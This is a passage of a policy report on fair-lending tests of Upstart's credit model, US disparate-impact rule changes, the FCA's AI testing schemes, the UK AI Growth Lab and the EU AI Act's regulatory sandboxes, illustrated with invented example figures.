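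To find one, the monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. Relman Colfax (2022) describes two of the resulting models in detail:

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan offer | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

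Both models would approve more Black applicants. Model 4 would bring every group to at least 0.90, but the monitor considered the loss of accuracy too large. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future models instead.

Upstart rejected the central part of that procedure, the rule for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough.

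### Is a small loss of accuracy a loss at all?

An invented example makes the disagreement easier to follow. A lender tests its current model and an alternative on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and measures both models' prediction errors on the same five sets of past loans.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 500 | 500 |
| Approved in group B | 400 | 460 |
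| Adverse impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Errors on the five sets | 480, 520, 500, 470, 530 | 485, 523, 504, 476, 532 |
| Average error | 500 | 504 |

The monitor first estimates the uncertainty in the current model's average. The five results vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 25.5, so the standard error of the average is 25.5/√5, or about 11, which gives a range of roughly 489 to 511. The alternative's average of 504 is inside that range, so the monitor would treat the alternative as good enough and expect the lender to adopt it.

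Upstart's method compares the models on each set. The alternative is worse on all five, by 5, 3, 4, 6 and 2 points. The average difference is 4 points, with a standard error of 0.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Upstart would conclude that the alternative is less accurate and keep the current model. Group B would then get 60 fewer approvals per 1,000 applicants than under the alternative.

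Both calculations are correct. Some sets of loans are harder to predict than others, and this affects both models alike. Upstart's method removes that shared variation, so it is better for finding out which model is more accurate. The monitor was asking whether the difference matters to a business that already accepts much larger variation in performance.

A weakness of the monitor's rule is that the loss of accuracy it permits depends on how the lender runs the test. For Upstart's real model, the rule permitted a loss of 10 points with five test sets but only about five points with 15 sets, although the company's business needs are the same in either case. Small losses could also add up if the lender adopted a slightly less accurate model at every update and then used it as the next benchmark.

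Upstart's rule has the opposite problem. With enough data, a lender can detect a difference too small to affect profits. Developers also tune the current model to minimise this error, so nearly every alternative will look slightly worse. In its final report, Relman Colfax (2024) warned that under such a rule lenders would "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, and elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart itself typically updated its model only for an improvement of at least one point, because updates cost money.

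Two further tests support the monitor's judgment of Model 2. In one experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans, and it did better on two of the five later sets. This evidence is limited because the monitor used a simplified version of Upstart's model and some information from the later loans had influenced the choice of variables. In the other test, Model 2 was as good as Upstart's model at identifying people who would default.

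The profit estimates give Upstart a better argument. A 3.6% fall in expected profit could matter to investors, who can take their money elsewhere. Upstart would earn more fees while its partners bore the direct loss. But the estimate assumes that Upstart's current predictions are exactly right, and the monitor found that the model overestimated defaults. The estimate also leaves out creditworthy applicants whom the model had rejected.

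A lender and a regulator could avoid much of this dispute by agreeing in advance how much expected profit the lender should give up for a given reduction in the gap. Neither statistical method can determine that amount, because it depends on how they weigh money against fairness. Courts and agencies have not set one. Some lenders already use a fixed limit, such as accepting alternatives that lower a standard measure of accuracy by up to 5%.

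### What changed at Upstart

The monitoring ended in March 2024 without agreement on the rule. Upstart had adopted most of the other recommendations, including testing before every update and the 0.90 threshold. It also developed a technique that uses a second model to look for disparities and help reduce them. Citing operating costs, however, it planned to use this technique for approval gaps mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, and a more traditional search method when the ratio was between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor did not verify how well either method worked.

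Upstart also proposed offering lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, whom it would identify by census tract. The monitor and the two organisations declined to collaborate on the plan, without judging its merits.

The public reports do not show that the gap for Black applicants narrowed. They are still far more informative than the CFPB's 2019 summary, because someone other than the lender tested the real model with real data and explained the method. The monitor said it knew of other companies that had used the reports to improve their own testing.

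### The letter ends and the sandbox closes

The CFPB issued Upstart a second no-action letter in November 2020, just before the monitoring began. The letter required the company to report significant changes to the model. In April 2022 Upstart said it wanted to add many new variables, and the CFPB asked for more time to review them. Upstart asked to end the letter instead, and the CFPB agreed in June. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the company wanted to respond promptly to market changes.

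By then the model was in large-scale use, and Upstart's partner banks had made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021. The company could leave the scheme just when the regulator wanted to look more closely, and continue lending. When a firm can leave an innovation scheme this easily, the regulator has little control over later versions of its algorithm.

In September 2019 the CFPB revised its no-action policy and opened the Compliance Assistance Sandbox, in which a firm could apply for approval of a specific product or practice. If the firm followed the terms in good faith, the approval protected it from liability under certain federal laws, including ECOA. An approval could therefore defeat claims by borrowers, whom Upstart's 2017 no-action letter had not stopped from suing.

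Razzano criticised this sandbox for serving neither consumers nor firms. The criticism about consumers is persuasive if officials approve a lending model based on the lender's own tests, because a borrower could then lose a legal remedy for a disparity that nobody independent had looked for. A careful review would reduce that risk but take time. An approval protected firms only while the product matched its description, and it did not cover state law. Upstart's experience suggests that this is a poor fit for a company that updates its model often, although a firm with a stable product might have found an approval more useful.

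In May 2022 the CFPB said its no-action and sandbox policies had "proved to be ineffective", Banking Dive reported, and it rescinded both that September. It issued new versions in January 2025, shortly before the change of administration. It is unclear whether either is still in effect in late 2026. Even if they are, a lender in Upstart's position would have less reason to apply, because the CFPB has since abandoned the rule that created much of the legal risk.

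### Disparate impact in lending law since 2026

ECOA does not mention disparate impact. Regulation B, the CFPB's rules under the Act, had recognised an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The Center represents plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits over the change. The CFPB wrote in its summary, reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that the amendments clarify "the obligations imposed by the statute".

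The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) calls this the first time the CFPB has taken the position that the Act does not authorise disparate impact liability. The agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the agency argues from the Act's wording that discrimination "on the basis of" race does not refer to the effects of an action.

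The courts may disagree with the CFPB. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but it relied partly on a phrase that ECOA lacks, which helps the CFPB's case. The CFPB's opponents can point out that for almost 50 years regulators read ECOA as allowing these claims.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes the first, which two non-profit organisations and two companies filed in Washington. One of the companies is BLDS, where the Upstart monitor's statistician worked. BLDS has expertise in the subject, but it also sells the kind of analysis that lenders may now stop buying. Rouzer describes the second suit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported then that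 the legal battle was continuing.

Unless a court overturns the rule, Regulation B no longer requires a federal test of a personal-loan model to measure the approval gap or search for alternatives. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so a check for close proxies still has a legal purpose. Upstart's model passed that check but failed the approval-gap test, so a scheme designed around the current federal rule could miss the main problem the monitor found.

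The rule also restricts one possible remedy, special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). Upstart's proposal used location instead, so the ban might not have applied to it directly.

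The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages and home improvement loans, though federal agencies have largely stopped bringing them. State law matters for other loans too. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules. A national lender that stops measuring approval gaps because the CFPB no longer requires it could still face claims in those states, without having looked for a fairer model.

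## Britain's AI testing schemes in finance

While American regulators were abandoning disparate impact, the FCA was expanding its help for firms that use AI. The FCA has no separate AI rulebook. In January 2025 its chief executive told the prime minister that it would rely on existing rules, and later that year it opened two schemes to help firms work under them. The Supercharged Sandbox is for prototypes, and AI Live Testing is for systems that firms are about to use with real customers.

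The FCA thought firms were cautious about using AI. In a survey it published with the Bank of England in November 2024, 75% of the 118 firms that responded already used AI, but mostly for internal work. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) was meant to help more of them use AI in consumer services.

### Prototypes in the Supercharged Sandbox

The Supercharged Sandbox is a more powerful version of the Digital Sandbox, the FCA's online test platform. Firms get access to fast processors, synthetic data sets, software tools and mentors. NayaOne provides the platform and the chipmaker NVIDIA supports the computing. Firms in the second cohort can also use Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

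According to its *Supercharged Sandbox* page, the FCA assesses whether a project is innovative and relevant to finance, whether it can be tested in the time available, whether it could benefit consumers, firms or markets, and whether it needs the sandbox rather than general advice. The FCA chose 22 of 132 applicants for the first cohort, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and 21 of 199 for the second, which runs from July to December 2026. Most participants are small technology companies, but the second cohort also includes the pension provider Scottish Widows and the debt charity Money Advice Trust.

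Participants build and test their prototypes, then present them to regulators, investors and other firms at a showcase. The scheme relaxes no rules and has little need to, because the first cohort worked with non-sensitive data and had no contact with live systems, according to NayaOne's *Inside the FCA’s Supercharged Sandbox Showcase*. A firm leaves with a prototype and some evidence of how it performs. The FCA warns that taking part does not mean it has approved or authorised the product.

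Several projects aim to widen access to finance for vulnerable or underserved people, but the selection criteria don't require a firm to check whether its product works equally well for different groups. A firm that ran this check on synthetic data would still have to repeat it in a live test.

### How AI Live Testing works

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, issued in January 2026 for the second cohort, set the entry conditions. A firm needs a working proof of concept, an important use for it in financial services, and plans to deploy it within a few months. It must have identified the risks and done some testing, and it must be able to show how it would test the system live. The project should also have the potential to contribute to economic growth. Where the service requires a licence, the FCA expects the firm to have one already, whereas much of the 2016 sandbox's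 work was helping firms get licensed.

Participation has three phases. In the discovery phase, the firm meets FCA specialists and Advai, a British company that tests AI systems, to discuss the system's purpose, design, governance and likely effects on customers. Together they identify the main risks. In the second phase, framework validation, they examine the firm's plans for testing before and after launch, mainly to see how well they address those risks. In the third phase, the firm runs the system in the live market and monitors it against the agreed measures, and the parties evaluate the findings together. Each cohort tests for about six months.

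Allen wanted regulators to have technical expertise independent of the firms they oversee, and Advai partly provides it. Its staff work on FCA laptops under confidentiality agreements and see everything a participant submits. But Advai also sells AI testing, so it would gain if the scheme made such testing standard practice.

The FCA may, at its discretion, give a participant individual guidance or waive or modify one of its rules. A firm leaves with a better monitoring plan and a clearer idea of what the FCA expects, but the scheme does not audit or certify the firm's system, so the firm has no official assessment to show customers.

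| | Supercharged Sandbox | AI Live Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Prototype | Nearly ready for launch |
| Tested on | Synthetic and curated data | Real customers and markets |
| First cohort | 22 participants | 7 firms |
| Second cohort | 21 participants | 8 firms |
| Technical partners | NayaOne, NVIDIA | Advai |
| Relief from rules | None | Possible waiver or modification of FCA rules |

The first live testing cohort began work in October 2025. In *FCA helps firms to test AI safely*, the FCA names Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* lists Aereve, Coadjute, Barclays, Experian, GoCardless, Scottish Widows again, UBS and Palindrome.

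These cohorts include far more large institutions than the FCA's original sandbox usually attracted. That is useful for studying discrimination, because a test on a big bank's customers can produce enough data to compare groups. It also means the FCA is giving some of the market's strongest firms privileged access to its advice. Scottish Widows has had a place in both live testing cohorts and in the Supercharged Sandbox.

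### The duties that still apply

The main protection in the FCA's rulebook is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also monitor the results and find out whether some groups, such as customers in vulnerable circumstances, do worse than others.

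The Consumer Duty does not require equal outcomes. A lender may refuse a larger share of one group if more of its members could not afford the loan. Customers cannot sue a firm simply for breaching the Duty, but they can complain to the ombudsman.

The Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. A practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the lender can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, but it is harder to judge whether a particular model is a proportionate way to do it. A lender would struggle to defend its choice if an equally accurate model had a much smaller gap between groups.

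Unlike the Equality Act, the Consumer Duty is the FCA's own rule, so the FCA could in principle modify parts of it for a test. The terms of AI Live Testing do not list any rules as off limits. There is no sign that the FCA intends to weaken the Duty this way, but a published list of off-limits rules would give customers more certainty.

Both laws depend heavily on firms examining their own results. A customer who receives a poor offer usually doesn't know what the same model offered other people.

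### Does anyone have to test for bias?

The FCA gave fairness much more attention in its April 2025 proposal than in its original sandbox standards. The proposal described an imaginary lender using an AI model for credit decisions and suggested measures such as loan approval rates and how interest rates and terms varied across demographic groups and regions. The lender might also track lending to small businesses and default rates in good and bad economic times. To limit harm, it could cap the number of loans, supplement the live test with historical data, or have staff review decisions.

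These were illustrations, and the FCA did not make them requirements. The 2026 terms do not mention "bias" or "fairness" and refer more generally to "consumer outcomes". A firm will therefore compare groups only to comply with the law, or if it, the FCA or Advai raises discrimination as a risk. Flexible terms make sense for a scheme that covers everything from chatbots to fraud detection, but the FCA could easily make comparing groups a condition of entry for lending and insurance models.

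The FCA's literature review on bias in supervised machine learning, where a model learns from past cases with known results, identifies data shaped by past decisions and exclusion as a main source of bias. Developers can add more bias through their choice of variables and models. The review concludes that technical fixes should be combined with human review and attention to context.

It is unclear whether the scheme has tested a model that decides who gets a loan. Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* lists debt resolution, financial advice and customer engagement among the first cohort's uses. Jones (2026), in *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*, names four uses in the second: investment suggestions, credit score insights for consumers, money laundering detection and identity checks. Neither list includes a lending model. Several of these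 uses could still lead to discrimination. For example, an identity check that rejects immigrants more often than other applicants may keep them from opening an account.

British data protection law lets organisations process data on ethnicity to monitor whether people are treated equally, so a bank without such data could ask customers to volunteer it, or estimate it as Upstart did. However, the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that some respondents asked the regulator to clarify what they could do about bias without causing unintended discrimination or breaking its rules.

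Many firms also buy their models, and respondents complained that suppliers may be unwilling or unable to disclose known biases and margins of error. A bank can still measure the gap between groups using only its customers' data and the model's decisions, but reducing the gap is harder without the supplier's help.

### Explanations and human review

Among other questions, the FCA wanted to explore whether firms should use a model whose output they cannot explain. Some respondents suggested that consistently good results might be enough. This argument is reasonable for a fraud detector if investigators later check its alerts, but much weaker for credit decisions. A refused applicant needs to know if the lender relied on a debt that belonged to someone else, and good average results will not reveal that.

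For human oversight, the FCA suggested procedures for staff to review and approve the model's decisions and a "stop button" for when problems arise. Respondents said that firms had no agreed framework for the human's role. They were also unsure what "reasonable steps" senior managers must take to avoid personal liability if an AI system goes wrong, and some said this was slowing adoption.

Technical teams often compare a model with the people who currently do the job, and respondents asked whether equal performance was good enough. A model can match those people on average and still be far worse for a minority. Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants in every group. A model that wrongly refuses 4% of the majority, who are nine tenths of applicants, and 14% of the minority has the same 5% error rate overall.

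### Monitoring after launch

Because customers and markets change after a test, some respondents wanted firms to track "outcome drift", meaning changes in who gets accepted, refused or flagged, as well as changes in the model itself. An invented lender shows why this needs figures for each group:

| Approved applicants | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (8,000 applicants a month) | 4,160 (52%) | 4,320 (54%) |
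| Group B (2,000 applicants a month) | 840 (42%) | 680 (34%) |
| Total | 5,000 (50%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The overall approval rate has not changed, so a lender that watches only the total would see no reason to investigate. With this many applicants, the change is too large to be due to chance. A large bank could detect it in a live test, unless the FCA and the bank had agreed on a much lower cap.

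In its 2025 proposal, the FCA expected participants to share relevant monitoring data, but under the 2026 terms it "may ask" for monitoring information. A participant that materially changes how it uses the AI must discuss the change with the FCA, which is sensible given how often Upstart updated its model. The terms create no reporting duty after the test ends, so the FCA then depends on its ordinary supervision and on firms' own monitoring under the Consumer Duty. A licensed firm could have launched its system without joining the scheme, so it may stay out if the FCA demands too much.

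### Late results and unanswered criticism

The FCA first planned to publish an evaluation of AI Live Testing in spring 2026, then postponed it to the end of the year. It now promises the report in the first quarter of 2027, according to its *FS25/5* page. The Paypers' *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme* (2026) reported that the second cohort should finish testing by the end of 2026. The delay is understandable, since the FCA extended the pilot to allow for tests that can take months. For the Supercharged Sandbox, the FCA has published application numbers and themes but no measurements of how well the prototypes worked or for whom.

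The FCA's proposed evaluation measures are also rather one-sided. They include the number of firms and types of models tested, the potential market impact, and "evidence of positive outcomes for consumers and markets". The FCA did not propose to count complaints, wrongful refusals, abandoned tests or gaps between groups. If the report omits these, it may show that firms found the scheme useful without showing whether it helped their customers.

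Consumers had little visible part in designing the scheme. The FCA invited views from everyone but particularly encouraged technology executives and AI suppliers to respond. It received 67 responses, including some from civil society organisations. The 34 respondents that agreed to be named include Advai, NatWest and Palindrome, which all later took part in the scheme, but no consumer organisations. This adds to the risk of regulatory capture, though it does not prove that capture occurred.

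In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that could expose consumers to serious harm. The committee called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. Some firms had asked for similar guidance in the consultation, saying that without clear direction they tended to plan for the worst case.

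The FCA maintains that its existing approach makes its expectations clear and leaves firms room to innovate. When it announced the second cohort in April 2026, the FCA (2026) promised a report later in the year on good and poor practice in AI. The report could help the many firms that never get into a test, and one respondent observed that firms are "more convinced by peer examples than theoretical advice". But examples are not binding, so the committee's criticism will remain largely valid unless the FCA also explains what its rules require in difficult cases, such as a profitable lending model with a large approval gap.

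### The proposed AI Growth Lab

The government wants a scheme for finance and other sectors that can change legislation, which the FCA cannot do. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the idea in *AI Growth Lab*, a call for evidence published in October 2025.

Under the proposal, Parliament would let ministers create a sandbox for a particular use of AI through secondary legislation, which receives less parliamentary scrutiny than an Act. Each participating firm would get a licence with its own safeguards, monitoring and restrictions. Either a central government body or a lead regulator would run the tests and could stop them at any time. If a test succeeded, ministers might be able to make the rule change permanent, again through secondary legislation.

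DSIT intends to set "red lines" that no sandbox could cross. They would include consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. Customers would keep their existing rights to redress. DSIT does not name equality law, though fundamental rights would presumably cover it.

These red lines will be hard to draw. For example, DSIT suggests testing AI that interprets medical scans without a human professional, which current radiation safety regulations do not allow. If every safety provision is a red line, this test cannot go ahead, so the government will have to decide which parts of a protective law are essential. The same problem would arise in finance if a firm wanted to replace a required human check with an algorithm.

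DSIT also expects participating companies to receive 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox. Neither funding study of the FCA's original sandbox supports a figure nearly that large.

In *What the AI Growth Lab gets right*, the Royal Statistical Society welcomes the idea but argues that the main obstacles to using AI are a lack of skills, poorly prepared data and the difficulty of matching data to what AI can do. Changing the law would not fix any of these. BILETA (2026), an association of technology law academics, wants the Lab to require explainable AI and representative synthetic training data. When Earl Russell asked in the House of Lords in March 2026 whether safety duties would be among the red lines, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the Lab would have safeguards (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

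So far the government has launched only an advisory version of the AI Growth Lab. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026) announced it in June, with legal services as the first sector and no change to legal requirements. Find Grant's *AI Growth Lab* notice states that participants get no funding, safe harbour or letters of comfort. Legal Futures' *Legal services lead way as government’s first AI Growth Lab* reported that other sectors would follow later in the year.

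The Regulating for Growth Bill is supposed to provide the power to change rules. In July, the government's guide *Regulatory sandboxes: what businesses can expect* (2026) promised time limits, legal safeguards and the ability to stop a test, but it did not repeat the list of red lines. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill would also require regulators to give more weight to growth without undermining their core objectives. In September, HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) said the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027.

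## The EU AI Act's sandboxes: legal design and safeguards

The EU has already made AI sandboxes part of its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, while Britain is still preparing its legislation for them. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The most likely users are companies that make "high-risk" systems, a category that includes tools for filtering job applicants and assessing people's credit. Under the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the requirements for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, so some sandboxes may open only four months before companies must comply.

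### How the fintech model entered AI law

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the Act's sandboxes to an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019. The group hoped sandboxes would promote innovation and help authorities learn to assess how experimental AI affects fundamental rights. The Commission included them in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act but made them optional for member states. During the negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states, added testing in real-world conditions. The final law requires member states to set up sandboxes, while companies can choose whether to join.

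The FCA built its sandbox for firms whose products did not fit existing rules. The EU instead attached sandboxes to a new law written for AI, mainly to help companies work out what that law requires. These sandboxes generally offer no waivers.

*A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truby, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proposes sandboxes as a complement to strict liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes even if the company was not careless. This helps victims, who may be unable to prove what went wrong inside a complex model, but it could also deter companies from developing useful systems. A sandbox would let companies find and fix dangerous faults under supervision before facing that liability on a large scale.

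The EU adopted AI sandboxes without much accompanying liability for harm from AI. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over such harm, though without strict liability. The EU's 2024 product liability directive applies strict liability to software, but it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination. A job applicant rejected by a biased system has to rely on equality or data protection law.

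McCarthy, who wrote the RegTech study, objected that the design of the AI sandboxes did not rest on sound evidence from fintech. The objection was fair, because the best comparison available when the Commission made its proposal was the first version of Cornelli and colleagues' study, which measured how much money the FCA's sandbox firms raised but not how their customers fared. If the AI Act's sandboxes have a different purpose, as a defender of the Act could argue, fundraising data would not have settled much either way, and the EU has even less evidence for its design.

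### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of the AI Act sets out the main rules for sandboxes. The EU amended it in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), the European Parliament adopted the package on 16 June and the Council endorsed it on 29 June. The amended text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, gives member states an extra year to open their sandboxes. They can also share one or join an existing one with equivalent coverage.

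The amendment also allows the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose AI models, to run an EU-wide sandbox. This sandbox would mainly serve companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. A start-up that builds on another company's model would normally go to a national authority.

The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan before the system goes on the market. The EU has added a duty to ensure "appropriate safeguards" without defining them, as the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 57* shows. The authority must give guidance and supervision, as appropriate, to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to check whether the company's countermeasures work. Fundamental rights include freedom from discrimination, so officials have a clearer reason to look for bias than FCA staff had under the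 FCA's sandbox standards.

The sandbox authority must involve the data protection authority if the system uses personal data, and any other authority whose responsibilities the system affects. Any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must lead to adequate countermeasures. If none would work, the authority can suspend the test or end the company's participation, and must tell the AI Office if it does either.

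When a company leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. If the company asks, the authority also gives it written proof of the activities it completed. The company can use both documents in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. Inspectors must take them "positively into account", but neither document certifies the system.

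A company that follows the sandbox plan, the terms of participation and, in good faith, the authority's guidance will not face administrative fines for breaking the AI Act. The protection also covers other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for them actively supervised the test and gave guidance on compliance. This protection is firmer than a no-action letter because it is written into the law. It resembles the narrow immunity that would encourage a bank to test a new payment monitor without fear of what the test might reveal.

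The company remains liable for any damage it causes to others during the test. Ahern points out that an authority could still declare that the company had broken the law, even if it imposed no fine.

### Using personal data to find bias

The AI Act requires companies to examine the data used to develop a high-risk system for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. The terms of Britain's AI testing schemes contain no equivalent requirement. But the Act doesn't limit how much a system's results may differ between groups, and a company can look for ethnic bias only if it knows or can estimate people's ethnicity.

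Ethnicity, health and religion are among the special categories of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. The 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which lets companies process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions. The processing must be strictly necessary, and synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate. The company must limit reuse, keep the data secure, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

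Companies can often make a good case that synthetic data are inadequate, since such data can hide a gap between groups. The new Article 4a covers organisations that use AI systems as well as those that develop them, so an employer could check a recruitment tool it had bought. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators in January 2026 to keep the strict necessity test and robust safeguards. Article 4a permits organisations to collect the data but does not require them to.

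Article 59 lets a sandbox participant develop and test an AI system using personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, such as patient records. The system must serve a substantial public interest in an area such as health, the environment, energy, transport or public services. The data must be necessary to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must be insufficient. The participant must keep the data in an isolated environment, monitor risks to the people whose data it uses, and delete the data afterwards. It may not use the processing to make decisions about those people.

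These conditions protect privacy well, but they exclude most commercial lending and recruitment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, pointed out in March 2026 that other sandbox projects still need their own legal basis under data protection law. A company that reuses old job applications because it assumes admission to a sandbox gives it the right to do so could therefore break the law.

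### Consent and reversal in real-world tests

Articles 60 and 61 set conditions for testing high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. Participants must give informed consent after the company tells them the test's purpose, conditions and length. They can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason and without suffering for it, and can ask the company to delete their data. Some law enforcement tests don't require consent, because asking for it would defeat the purpose of the test. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once by another six.

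The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This gives people more protection than the FCA's default standards, under which a retail customer might not learn about a test.

It is less clear how these conditions apply inside a sandbox. The amended Article 57 requires a sandbox plan to incorporate the real-world testing plan from Articles 60 and 60a, where one applies, but it does not repeat the rule on consent. An authority that wants to avoid doubt can write requirements for consent and reversal into each plan.

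A company that prefers not to enter a sandbox can send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision. An overworked authority could therefore let a risky test begin because nobody had read the plan in time. Australia's enhanced sandbox has a similar rule and the same weakness.

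Small companies get priority access to the sandboxes. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that the 2026 amendments extended this priority to small mid-caps, companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. Priority makes the scheme fairer to companies that cannot afford specialist lawyers and should reduce the advantage large firms have in the FCA's AI Live Testing. But small companies also tend to have less data, which makes gaps between groups harder to detect. A start-up can overcome this problem if a large customer provides enough applications for the test.

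### The missing detailed rules

Article 57 leaves most practical details to an implementing regulation, which is a set of binding rules that the European Commission adopts itself. The Commission published a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025. The draft would let any company within the scope of the AI Act apply, alone or with an organisation that wants to use its system. Authorities would consider whether the project needs a sandbox, how much they could learn from it, and how innovative, mature, economically viable and beneficial to society it is. They would have to decide within three months, and rejected applicants could appeal, which the FCA does not allow.

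Participation would normally be free for small companies. Larger ones might have to pay a fee in proportion to the authority's costs.

Under the draft, a sandbox plan must include the objectives, an end date, the legal requirements the project will cover, and whether it involves personal data. Where the risks make them necessary, the plan must also set out safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents. It does not have to include a comparison of outcomes between groups. Because the company and the authority choose which requirements to cover, they could examine a system's technical documentation and human oversight without checking for bias.

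The exit report would be due within two months. It would describe the main regulatory issues, how the participants resolved them, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases. The authority could publish the full report only if the company agreed, but it could publish non-confidential key findings. Any follow-up after the test would be voluntary.

The EDPS recommended that this draft require each plan to specify which kinds of personal data the company may use and how it will protect the people concerned. It also doubted that authorities could judge a project's economic viability, a criterion that does not appear in the AI Act.

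Most importantly, the EDPS asked the Commission to clarify that sandbox authorities and the bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, need to consult and assist each other. The AI Act lets the rights bodies request documents about high-risk systems, but neither the Act nor the Commission's draft explains when a sandbox authority should ask for their advice. A technology regulator with little experience of discrimination law could therefore decide on its own whether a gap in outcomes between groups is serious enough to stop a test.

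The EDPS also suggested sandboxes for particular technologies, alongside sector-specific ones. A language model may produce biased text for the same reason in a bank and a hospital, and an authority that sees only the bank's system may notice the bias without finding its cause.

Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament research note from April 2026, reported that the Commission had not yet adopted the rules. It is unclear whether it has since. The December draft still contains the old 2026 deadline, so the Commission would at least have to update that. Until the rules are final, national authorities have to design their schemes without knowing exactly what will apply.

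On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) calls it "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". According to Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU law, the Commission intends the recommendation for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. It would therefore not supply the rules that the AI Act's sandboxes still lack.

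Member states have agreed on the principles, The Brussels Times reported on 4 December in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The non-binding recommendation calls on governments to set clear conditions on who can take part, who is liable, how to protect confidential information, and how a product can reach the market after a test. It also calls for procedures to stop harmful experiments and guidance on evaluating sandboxes. Sandboxes under these principles may grant temporary exemptions from the law. The newspaper's account mentions no check for unequal treatment, which would be especially useful where a government has relaxed a protective rule.

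### A recruitment system in the sandbox

Suppose a start-up sells software that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. It enters a national sandbox with a large employer, which has kept 2,000 old applications, half of them from an ethnic minority. The figures are invented:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Past applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Able to do the job | 300 | 300 |
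| Chosen by recruiters | 300 | 200 |
| Recommended by the software | 300 | 200 |
| Chosen by both | 270 | 180 |

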